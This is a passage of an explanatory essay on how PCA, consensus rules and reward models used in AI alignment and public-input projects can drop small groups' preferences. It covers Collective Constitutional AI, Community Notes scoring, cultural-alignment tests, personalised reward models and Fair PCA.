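In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write a "constitution" for a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a grader model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these choices are used to train another model. Anthropic's employees had written the existing principles, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

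| Step | What the organisers did | What could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Chose 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, all with some familiarity with generative AI | The views of everyone else, including people who had not followed AI |
| Moderation | Cut 1,127 statements to 275 | Statements they judged hateful, irrelevant, unclear or technically infeasible |
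| Grouping | Ran PCA to two dimensions, then k-means, which gave two groups | Outlooks that cut across both axes |
| Selection | Took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723 | Any statement with less than 72.3 percent support in either group |
| Merging | Combined similar statements into 75 principles | The number of people who had proposed each idea |

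The groups had 708 and 386 members. The total exceeds 1,002, probably because these counts come from the raw data. Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, explains that the organisers later removed invalid participants. They chose 95 ideas to match the number in the company's own constitution, because a public constitution of similar length seemed less likely to cause trouble in training.

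The selection rule would have excluded a small group's proposals no matter how many axes the organisers had kept. Neither share in the product can exceed 1, so a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3 percent support in both groups. An idea that only ten people like can't get close to that. But reducing the data to two axes took away a small group's chance to block other people's proposals.

The organisers rejected some statements because they had little support in either group, such as "AI should have emotion" and a statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. They rejected others because the two groups disagreed about them, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. PCA had kept at least part of this disagreement, since it appeared between the groups,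 but the consensus rule then removed it. The finished constitution therefore doesn't specify what the model should do when liberty and collective welfare conflict.

A minority's interests did better where the majority sympathised. One principle is that responses should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, something Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically mention. This shows that most participants supported accessibility, but not that the process would have kept a demand that disabled people made and others disliked.

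The data were also too thin to reveal much about small groups. On average, participants voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements. If Polis had assigned statements at random, two typical participants would have voted on only about five of the same ones. With so little overlap, a pattern shared by ten people would have been hard to detect with PCA, even if more axes had been kept.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". This description is slightly unfair, because the consensus rule prevented the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it is correct for people whose outlook matched neither group, because the rule did not protect them.

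Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model and the one trained on the company's principles did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Huang and colleagues describe one gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. In a comparison with American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

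None of these tests measured what happened to minority outlooks. The stereotype test checks whether a model makes prejudiced assumptions about disabled people, but not whether it acts as they would want. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. They acknowledge that doing so could help ensure that marginalised people are represented. Anthropic also said it was unsure whether, in merging the statements, it had struck the right balance between representing opinion faithfully and making the training work.

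### Later public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since this experiment, Anthropic has reportedly been moving away from lists of principles such as "choose the response that is least racist" towards a document that explains its reasons to the model (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*). Later public input exercises have relied less on PCA, but they can still lose minority worldviews.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of up to 20 prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with a model applying the Spec about 80 percent of the time. That average could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a few people disagreed with most of them. OpenAI based its proposed changes to the Spec on shared preferences and left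 disagreements to future research. The project also excluded people who couldn't read English. A minority outlook could therefore be lost through recruitment or the focus on shared preferences, even if the data are never reduced to a few dimensions.

The same participants had also written and rated criteria for a good response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria in two versions in *CoVal*. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, including some that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

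One example is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version of the criteria includes explaining the Islamic context. The core version drops this because it conflicted with a criterion to avoid religious commentary, but keeps a request for simple analogies, which few people would object to. A rule that favours compatible criteria will tend to keep uncontroversial advice about style and lose disputed points of substance.

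The core version still predicted people's preferences about as well as the full one. In a new round of rankings, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time under either version. This is good evidence that the core criteria describe the typical participant, but the test could hardly detect harm to a small group. If the core version's accuracy fell from 60 to 40 percent for 2 percent of participants, its overall accuracy would drop by only 0.4 percentage points.

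Rare criteria count for more in the full version, because a criterion's weight grows only with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. At the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person wrote and rated. OpenAI published the full set, so researchers can also reweight the data.

Anthropic has meanwhile turned to interviews. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people in 159 countries answered open-ended questions from an AI interviewer, and Claude sorted what they most wanted from AI into categories. In a representative sample of this size, even an outlook held by one person in a thousand would have about 80 supporters, but whether anyone notices them depends on the categories. Anthropic says that findings from such interviews help shape how it builds Claude,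 though this influence is much less direct than that of a principle used in training.

### Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short notes correcting or adding context to posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, sets out a model that predicts each rating:

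**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ**

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is large when the two match. The note's score is iₙ, its appeal beyond what viewpoint and generosity explain. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its score was at least 0.40. The software estimates all these numbers without anyone labeling raters as left or right, by fitting the formula to past ratings with a penalty that discourages large values.

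Suppose 100 equally generous people rate a note, half of them at each end of the viewpoint scale. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, μ is 0.5, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. If everyone at one end rates the note helpful and everyone at the other rates it unhelpful, the viewpoint term explains the whole split, and the note scores 0. If all 100 people rate it helpful, it scores 0.5 and X displays it.

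Suppose six of the 100, three at each end, reject the note for a reason unrelated to the scale, perhaps because it misdescribes their small religious community. Support is 94 percent at both ends, so the score is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, and the note still appears. It would take eleven such objectors to bring the score below 0.40.

People whose disagreements lie off the scale can therefore still vote, but they don't count as a viewpoint whose approval a note needs. The formula has no term for what the six have in common. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) writes the same model with an explicit error term, assumed to be independent across raters. The six objections would end up partly in that term, although they aren't independent, because all six people object for the same reason.

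If the six also reject most of the other notes they see, the model will estimate a low iᵤ for each of them and discount their objections as harshness. The model also misrepresents raters with short records. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the penalty pulls new raters' estimated viewpoints towards zero, so they look neutral until they have rated enough notes. Raters whose disagreements are unrelated to the scale could look neutral for much longer.

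The designers had a good reason to use one axis. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), they wanted to avoid fitting noise while the programme had few contributors, and expected to add dimensions as it grew. There is now enough data to try more dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits two axes to the ratings that X publishes, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* uses 200 dimensions to measure how similar raters are.

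A second axis would not by itself give the six a veto. A note's score is based on the rating the model predicts for someone at zero on every axis. On an axis that separates six people from 94, the penalty would probably place the 94 close to zero, so the six would still lower the score only slightly. Protecting them would also require a different consensus rule.

The consensus rule can also hide an accurate note that only one side accepts. The raters are X users who volunteer, so a group that doesn't use X has no influence. There does not seem to be a published estimate of how often X displays notes over the objections of a group whose views the scale doesn't capture.

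### Placing language models on the cultural map

Researchers also use the Inglehart–Welzel map to test whose values a language model expresses. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map by applying PCA to survey answers to its ten original questions. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare its position on the map with each country's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier study of this kind placed every model it tested in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map, near Scandinavia and Western Europe.

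*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the procedure with newer models. Like Inglehart and Welzel, it starts from national averages. It then asks each model all ten questions under several versions of the instructions, tells the model to give only the answer, and calculates the model's position on the same two axes.

A model can match a country's position exactly while resembling few of the people who live there. For any fixed set of answers that a model gives,

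**average squared distance to a country's people = (distance to the country's average)² + variance of the people around that average**

The test estimates only the first term, so a model with lukewarm answers about religion could match a country split between fervent and indifferent believers. Averaging causes this loss, so it would remain even if researchers compared all ten questions separately.

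PCA then loses more information by reducing ten averages to two coordinates. A model's answers could be more devout than a country's average and more permissive about abortion, and the two differences could cancel out on the map. The two axes also miss most of the differences between individuals, so a model could match one person's position on the map and still differ from that person on most of the survey's questions.

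A small minority barely changes a national average, so if a model is called "aligned" with a country because it is close to that average, we still know almost nothing about how it would treat the minority.

The formula also shows that a model far from a country's average is further from its people, on average, than a model close to that average. So if every model lands near Scandinavia, that is real evidence of a poor fit with more traditional countries. The test is much better at detecting a mismatch than at confirming a match. There were also practical reasons to choose these questions, which large studies have used for two decades and which allow comparison with a well-known map.

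These tests have no consensus rule, but the choice of data can still exclude people. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* includes only countries with complete data on all ten questions, which leaves 88, compared with 107 in Tao and colleagues' work. Most of the difference comes from European countries where the survey lacks answers to some questions, so everyone in those countries is excluded, whatever their outlook.

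No study of this kind seems to have measured how well a model that matches a country's position fits the views of that country's minorities. The survey files contain individual answers, so researchers could count how many people in each country gave roughly the same ten answers as the model, then repeat the count for each religious or ethnic group the survey records.

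## What happens to minority preferences in reward models?

Public consultations and cultural maps affect AI systems only indirectly. Reward models affect them more directly, because their scores steer training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can lose a minority's preferences because it has too few dimensions to express them, or because the minority supplied too little of the training data. These problems need different remedies, but studies of reward models don't always separate them.

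### One score for everybody

The standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

**P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same request. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

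The formula does not include who made each choice. If 99 percent of people prefer A and 1 percent prefer B, the model learns a reward gap of 4.6. It would learn the same gap if everyone preferred A but pressed the wrong button once in a hundred times, so a minority preference has the same effect on the model as careless answers.

Bradley–Terry training also acts as a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours compromises, which can help a large minority. Suppose 55 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but the compromise, B, has the higher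 Borda score, 0.725 against 0.55, because everyone prefers it to C. If the second group is 1 percent of people instead, A ranks first, with a score of 0.99 against 0.505 for B.

The next stage of training can widen the gap. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the AI system for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets how much weight the scores get relative to the penalty. Suppose the original system gave A and B equally often, and 99 percent of people prefer A. The trained system gives B 1 percent of the time with β = 1, but only about once in 9,800 times with β = 2. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the individual choices with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then can't distinguish a 51 percent majority from a unanimous one.

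In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what is lost by keeping only the most popular response. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which some people would give as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others as 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one response, so picking a single winner discarded a response that a majority had found acceptable.

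That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each person had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported response. The count therefore shows that participants often accepted several responses, but not that they judged from different cultural standpoints. The evidence for different standpoints comes from the reasons participants wrote down.

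Chua and colleagues also report that response A won 57 times under the single-winner rule, against 36 for B and 14 for C, although majorities accepted all three about equally often. Ties are common with only three judges. If ties went to the earlier letter, three equally popular responses would win about 56, 31 and 19 times on average, so tie-breaking probably explains most of A's lead.

*Hidden Consensus* tests a way of counting judgements, not a trained reward model. A trained reward model would give similar scores to similarly popular responses. The discarded responses also had majority support, and the 79 percent excludes any response that only one of the three judges accepted, so the study provides little evidence about minority preferences.

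### Preferences outside the shared basis

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for every response, so they can get a preference wrong even when everyone holds it. Suppose a model's only feature is the length of the answer. Everyone prefers a 300-word answer to two short ones, but also prefers the 30-word answer to the 60-word one, which contains a mistake. The model fits these preferences best by scoring longer answers higher, which ranks the two short answers in the wrong order. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the same thing can happen with any number of features, if the score is a weighted sum of them. Training selects the weights that best fit all the comparisons together, and those weights can get a unanimous preference wrong when few other comparisons support it.

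Personalised reward models add another restriction. One well-known method, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, gives each user their own scores but builds them all from a shared reward basis, a small set of reward directions common to everyone. In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the score that user u gives response y to prompt x is

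**r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u**

An existing reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, the embedding e(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in these experiments. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, where each column is one way of scoring responses. The K numbers in w_u are weights for how much each column matters to user u. With K = 8, the method describes a person's preferences with eight numbers instead of 4,096. It can then keep V fixed and learn a new user's weights from a handful of choices. This is the usual argument for compression, and it is a good one, because most people won't make thousands of comparisons to set up a chatbot.

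However, every user's scores have to come from the same K directions. V w_u always lies in the span of V, the set of all weighted sums of its columns, so no choice of weights can express a part of someone's real preference that is perpendicular to that span. Truncating a PCA has the same effect, although the columns of V are trained to predict people's choices rather than to capture variance.

For example, suppose the columns of V reward detail and warmth, but ten of 1,000 users care mainly about whether a recipe follows their religion's dietary rules. If two recipes are equally detailed and warm, the model gives both the same score for each of these users, whatever their weights, so it cannot predict which one they prefer. As with OpenAI's core criteria, errors for so few people would barely change overall accuracy, so a developer who tracks only overall accuracy would have little reason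 to add a column.

LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so no user can penalise what a column rewards. Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect on 60 simulated users, many of whom had opposite tastes. With one column, LoRe predicted their choices 51 percent of the time, about as well as guessing. A version that allowed negative weights reached 89 percent with one column, and LoRe needed a second column to match it. Preferences can therefore be erased when a model has too few directions, or directions that users can't weight negatively. But the test also supports compression, because accuracy levelled off by four columns.

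A shared basis also depends on who is in the training data. Kang (2026) proves in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that personalised training can be efficient only if users' weights together cover every reward direction that could change which response is best for someone. If no user in the data cares about a direction, the system has no good way to learn it. A direction that 1 percent of users care about counts as covered, but it adds only about a hundredth as much to the average in Kang's condition as a direction that all users care about just as strongly. The result assumes that the best response always beats the second best by a clear margin, which real preferences often won't satisfy.

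### Principal components of chosen and rejected responses

Another method applies PCA directly to preference data. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 pairs of responses, some judged by people and some by a GPT model. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They ran PCA on the differences and used each component as a reward head, which scores a response by its position along that component. This gave 2,048 heads for a small Gemma model and 4,096 for a larger Llama model.

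They tested the 100 heads with the most variance on two benchmarks. The first head, which has the most variance of all, had the best overall accuracy. On the RewardBench benchmark it scored 73.5 percent with Gemma and 86.9 percent with Llama, slightly better than a single reward head that Luo and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way. But for some attributes of a response, the best head came much further down the list:

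| Model | Attribute | Best head (numbered from 0) | Accuracy of best head | Accuracy of the trained single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Humour | 9 | 96.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning | 32 | 82.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemma | Scientific rigour | 34 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama | Linguistic creativity | 37 | 98.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama | Humour | 7 and 37 | 95.2% | 89.3% |

An analyst who kept only the first few components would have discarded several of these heads. Jolliffe found the same pattern in weather data, where components with little variance were good predictors.

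The accuracies of the best heads are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues used the same questions to pick each head from 100 candidates and to report its score. Some attributes had little more than 80 questions. On a test of that length, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64 percent on average. The scores in the table are too high for luck to explain entirely, but luck may well have affected which of several good heads scored highest.

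A fairer test combines the heads, using a few examples to weight each one. With five examples per attribute, the combined Gemma heads averaged 90.0 percent on the second benchmark, compared with 71.4 percent for the trained single head. But 100 random directions combined in the same way reached 84.8 percent, so about 70 percent of the improvement came from having many adjustable heads and the rest from choosing them with PCA. With Llama, random directions achieved at most about a third of the improvement.

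For minority preferences, the more serious limitation is that these components describe variation among texts, not among people. The data don't record who made each choice. If every annotator had chosen the opposite response, each difference would have changed sign, but PCA would have found the same components, because squaring the differences removes their signs. The choices matter later, when someone decides which end of a component is good and how much weight it gets. The size of a component therefore depends on how much the responses in each pair differ in that respect, whether most people care about it or hardly anyone does.

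Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads beyond the first 100, and they say the last ones might contain noise or "meaningful subtleties". Using more than 100 heads did not noticeably improve accuracy on their benchmarks. But those benchmarks cover common attributes such as humour and safety, and Luo and colleagues left out categories with too few examples to test reliably. A preference that matters to few people would probably be in one of those categories.

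### Small groups in simulated populations

To measure what happens to a minority, researchers need to know who belongs to it, so Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated the users in *PAFO*. In their version of the DSP dataset, each prompt has five responses in different styles, and each of 500 simulated users always prefers one style. The majority group consists of the 60 percent who prefer academic style and the 25 percent who prefer business style. The minority group is the remaining 15 percent, split equally among literature, entertainment and normal styles. The reward model has to predict whether a user will choose their favourite style over another one picked at random.

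An ordinary Bradley–Terry model was right 78.76 percent of the time for the majority and 31.47 percent for the minority, much worse than guessing. A result like this is unavoidable when the model uses the same scores for everyone. If it ranks the five styles, its predictions are always right for users who prefer the top style, and right 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent of the time for users who prefer the second through fifth. Ranking the styles by popularity puts the three minority styles last, so average accuracy for the users who prefer them is 25 percent. More data from minority users would not help unless it changed the order, which would put other users at the bottom. The loss here comes from compressing everyone's preferences into one score, and it falls on users who prefer the less popular styles.

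Personalised models ought to avoid this, since they can learn a different ranking for each user. Zhao and colleagues compared several:

| Model on the DSP data | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one score for everybody | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL, personalised | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO, personalised | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF, personalised | 69.67% | 78.40% |
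| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| P-RLHF trained further on minority users only | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| PAFO | 74.47% | 78.72% |

VPL and GPO summarise each user's past choices in a learned code. For minorities, VPL was slightly less accurate than the model that ignores who the user is, and GPO was only about two points more accurate. P-RLHF, which gives the model a learned representation of each user, closed most of the gap. Personalisation can therefore work for minorities, but how well it works evidently depends a great deal on how the model represents users.

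PAFO starts from P-RLHF. Zhao and colleagues train one copy of the model on everyone's data and train another copy further on the minority's data. They then train a single model to reproduce the first copy's judgements for majority users and the second copy's for minority users. The final model works without group labels, but somebody has to supply them during training, so the method can't help a minority that nobody has identified.

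Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imbalanced data. Common preferences contribute more examples, which mostly pull the model in the same direction, while rare ones contribute few. The P-RLHF results fit that explanation. The minority group supplied only about 1,500 training comparisons, 20 from each of 75 users, but further training on them alone raised accuracy for the group to 82.73 percent, so the model had enough capacity and data to learn these preferences. Competition from the majority's examples had held the minority's accuracy down, since the same extra training cut the majority's accuracy to about 49 percent.

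The same explanation may not hold for VPL and GPO. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the number of dimensions these models use to describe a user, so having too few dimensions could partly explain the models' poor results.

The second dataset, Personal-LLM, has a different kind of minority. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom scores responses with a personal mixture of ten existing reward models. They set the mixtures so that most users follow just one of the ten. For each user, they calculated how often the other users would agree with that user's choices, and they called the 15 percent with the least agreement the minority. These 15 users need not agree with one another, so some of them have idiosyncratic outlooks. The Bradley–Terry model scored 56.67 percent for the minority and 87.88 percent for the rest, while PAFO scored 75.00 and 91.06 percent.

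Both simulations make minority preferences unusually easy to learn. The simulated users never change their minds or answer carelessly, and on DSP each has one clear preference that applies to every prompt. A real religious minority might differ from other users on only a few subjects.

### Looking for personal preferences in real data

Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences in the choices of real people. They used PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which has 15,000 participants in five countries. From the second they took 200 users who had made at least 50 usable comparisons in English. Their method starts from the shared reward basis but splits each user's weights in two:

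**w_u = w̄ + δ_u**

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is specific to user u. Setting every δ_u to zero and measuring the change in accuracy shows how much the personal part adds.

The personal terms did not measurably improve predictions on Community Alignment. The existing reward model that supplied the embeddings was right 64 percent of the time and the new method about 67 percent, but removing all the personal terms changed the new method's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The terms also didn't help for users with more than 250 comparisons, or when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the terms small. For 60 new users, learning personal weights from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone. The personal terms brought no reliable improvement on PRISM either.

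A result like this could mean that people's preferences hardly differ, or that the method can't find the differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested whether it could find differences they had planted. Among 60 simulated users, predictions from a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than those from another user's, while on the real data the difference was about zero. They also took the real PRISM embeddings and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method can therefore detect strong differences even with as little data per person as PRISM provides.

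These controls make it unlikely that most PRISM users differ strongly in ways the method could represent. They provide much less evidence about weak or rare preferences, because the planted preferences were strong and consistent. The method also relies on one frozen embedding, and a feature that matters only to a minority may be hard to read from that embedding before V is involved. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data, and note that even in the simulation the method matched only about half of users to their own preferences. According to Kang, other studies disagree about whether personalised methods outperform ordinary ones.

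The negative result conflicts with the original claims for LoRe. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0 percent accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5 percent for a single shared score, despite averaging fewer than four training examples per user. Eldagla and colleagues traced the conflict to a bug in LoRe's published code. The code formatted the chosen response as ordinary text but left the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. After they fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

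They add that Bose's team, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to this bug. The explanation is incomplete, since it is unclear how the bug would have produced the 71.0 percent that Bose and colleagues published for PRISM, which is far below 98 percent. Until someone publishes corrected results, LoRe's advantage on PRISM is weak evidence that personal weights help. The correction does not address the advantage of about 3 to 6 points that Bose and colleagues also reported on summaries of Reddit posts.

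### Truncation, imbalance or too little data

If adding dimensions restores a minority's accuracy and nothing else changes, then having too few dimensions caused the loss. Two losses clearly meet this test. A single score for everyone can't represent opposite tastes, and a shared basis with one column and no negative weights fails in the same way until it gets a second column. Both demonstrations use simulated users and the most extreme compression possible. No one seems to have gradually increased the number of columns for a population with a known small minority and reported the minority's accuracy at each step. We therefore don't know how often a basis of five or ten columns leaves out a real minority's preferences.

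If accuracy for the minority improves when its examples count for more, with the number of dimensions unchanged, then imbalance was causing the low accuracy. This happened with P-RLHF on the DSP data, where Zhao and colleagues raised the minority's accuracy by 3 points by giving its examples at most 1.3 times the normal weight. Adding columns to a shared basis may not help such a minority much, because training could use them to fit the majority more closely.

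With current data on real people, researchers often can't tell whether there is a loss at all. Suppose personal weights raised accuracy by 20 points for 1 percent of the users in Community Alignment and didn't change it for the others. Average accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, which is about as much as the results of Eldagla and colleagues vary between runs. In their sample of 200, that 1 percent would be two people. Checking users one at a time is also hard, because a typical PRISM user has only about 15 test comparisons, so the standard error of an accuracy estimate is about 12 points. To detect such a group, researchers would need to know who its members are and pool their results.

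Many preference datasets can't support even that check, because they don't record which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, a population split between two strong, opposite preferences looks the same as one in which nobody cares. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild assumptions about how people choose. Developers who record which choices came from the same annotator may therefore be able to make this distinction, whether they train separate reward models for clusters of users, use a calibrated ensemble of models, or give everyone the same scores.

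## Can dimension reduction be made fair to small groups?

Researchers can make dimension reduction fairer to a small group if they know who belongs to it, but they can do much less for an outlook when nobody knows who holds it. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, Fair PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the axes that minimise total error, while Fair PCA finds axes that limit the loss of accuracy for whichever group loses most.

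### Unequal errors in groups of equal size

Samadi and colleagues tested ordinary PCA on two data sets, neither about values. One contains photographs of faces, each reduced to 1,764 pixels, and the other describes credit-card customers by 21 attributes. When PCA kept few axes, the average reconstruction error was higher for women's faces than for men's, and higher for customers with less education than for those with more. At 20 axes, the gap between women and men was up to about 10 percent of the total error.

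The gap remained when the researchers drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear, so the larger number of men in the face data does not explain all of it. Even a group as large as the others can vary in directions that the shared axes miss. Kassab, George and colleagues (2024) show this with artificial data in *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, which applies the same idea to a relative of PCA. They created three groups of equal size, two of which varied in nearly the same directions. Summaries with few dimensions usually described the third group worst, because the directions shared by the other two carried twice the weight.

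### Loss instead of raw error

Fair PCA does not try to equalise the groups' raw errors. It uses a measure that Samadi and colleagues call loss:

**loss of a group = its average error under the shared axes − its average error under its own best axes**

Both terms use the same number of axes, d. Fair PCA picks the d shared axes that minimize the largest group loss.

To see why the subtraction matters, suppose one group's answers all follow a party line, so a single axis reproduces them exactly. Another group's answers scatter equally in every direction, so every axis leaves that group with the same large error. A rule that minimised only the larger raw error would rate every axis equally, and could choose one that describes the first group badly without helping the second. Fair PCA keeps the party axis because the scattered group does no worse under it than under an axis of its own, which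 means neither group has any loss.

Raw error can also understate a problem. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) reports that women's loss in the face data was about 5 to 10 times men's, although the raw errors differed by only about 10 percent. Samadi and colleagues proved that with two groups, the best solution always gives both the same loss. For the face data, that shared loss was roughly midway between men's and women's losses under ordinary PCA, so accuracy rose for women's faces and fell for men's.

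### What Fair PCA does for the ten people

When ordinary PCA keeps only two axes, it drops the axis of the ten people in a thousand. Suppose the survey records who the ten are, and that their views on religion and economics vary as much as everyone else's. Measured from the overall average, their mean squared position is about 99σ² along their own axis, 11σ² along the religious axis and 6σ² along the economic one. The two axes that best represent the ten are therefore their own and the religious one, while the religious and economic axes best represent the other 990.

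Under ordinary PCA, the ten have a loss of 99σ² − 6σ² = 93σ² and the others have none. If the ten's axis replaced the economic one, the ten would have no loss and the others would have a loss of 6σ² − 1σ² = 5σ². Fair PCA nearly makes this replacement. It keeps the religious axis and adds one 13 degrees from the ten's axis, tilted towards the economic axis, so that both groups have a loss of about 4.7σ².

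The average error for the ten falls from 196σ² to about 108σ², while for the other 990 it rises by 5 percent, from 98σ² to about 103σ². But the chart now shows only about a twentieth of the variation along the economic axis, which was the population's second-largest disagreement. In total, the error falls by about 880σ² for the ten and rises by about 4,700σ² for the others. Someone who prefers the fair axes has to think that a large loss to each of a few people is worse than a small loss to each of many.

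The tilt also misplaces the ten on economics. Their real average is in the centre, but when the analyst rebuilds their answers from the two axes, they appear almost one standard deviation to the left or right of it. The side is arbitrary, because tilting the axis either way gives the same losses.

### How the algorithm works

Finding the fairest axes is harder than ordinary PCA because there is no direct formula for them. Samadi and colleagues proceed in four steps:

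1. They run PCA on each group separately to find its error under its own best d axes.
2. They let the summary keep a direction partially. Ordinary PCA gives each direction a weight of 1 (kept) or 0 (dropped), but here a weight can lie anywhere in between, provided the weights add up to at most d. This relaxation turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve, and the solution minimises the larger group loss.
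3. They fix the directions and solve a simpler problem for the weights alone. This rounding step leaves at most two weights between 0 and 1.
4. They convert each weight w into a shrinkage factor, 1 − √(1 − w), and multiply people's positions along that direction by it. This reproduces the losses calculated in the earlier steps.

For the ten people, the relaxed solution can give the religious axis a weight of 1, the ten's axis 0.95 and the economic axis 0.05. After conversion, the summary keeps everyone's full religious position, 77 percent of their position along the ten's axis and 3 percent of their economic position. Both groups lose 4.7σ², as they did with the tilted axis, but the summary now uses three dimensions. This is the "one extra dimension" in the paper's subtitle. The algorithm may need d + 1 dimensions to match the best possible choice of d dimensions.

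Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved that two groups never need the extra dimension, because every corner solution of the relaxed problem uses at most d dimensions. The tilted axis in the example is such a solution.

The semidefinite program is slow on large tables, so in practice Samadi and colleagues run ordinary PCA repeatedly, adjusting the groups' weights each time. This took at most 10 to 20 rounds, and less than a minute for data with up to about a thousand dimensions. Fair PCA should therefore be fast enough for an ordinary survey with two groups.

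### More than two groups

With k groups, the 2018 algorithm could need k − 1 extra dimensions. Tantipongpipat and colleagues reduced this to

**⌊√(2k + ¼) − 3/2⌋**

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Number of groups | Extra dimensions, 2018 bound | Extra dimensions, 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 99 | 12 |

Under these bounds, twelve extra dimensions are enough to match the fairest d-dimensional summary of 100 groups, but that summary may still describe most of the groups badly. Suppose the survey contained thirty minorities of ten people, each with its own axis and each as distinctive as the original ten. The fairest two axes would then be the religious and economic ones that ordinary PCA already keeps, because they describe part of everyone's views, while an axis that helps one minority does almost nothing for the other 29. Each minority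 would still have a loss of about 93σ², and describing all thirty well would take about thirty more axes.

### Other definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to minimising the largest loss. Applied to the ten people, they give quite different results:

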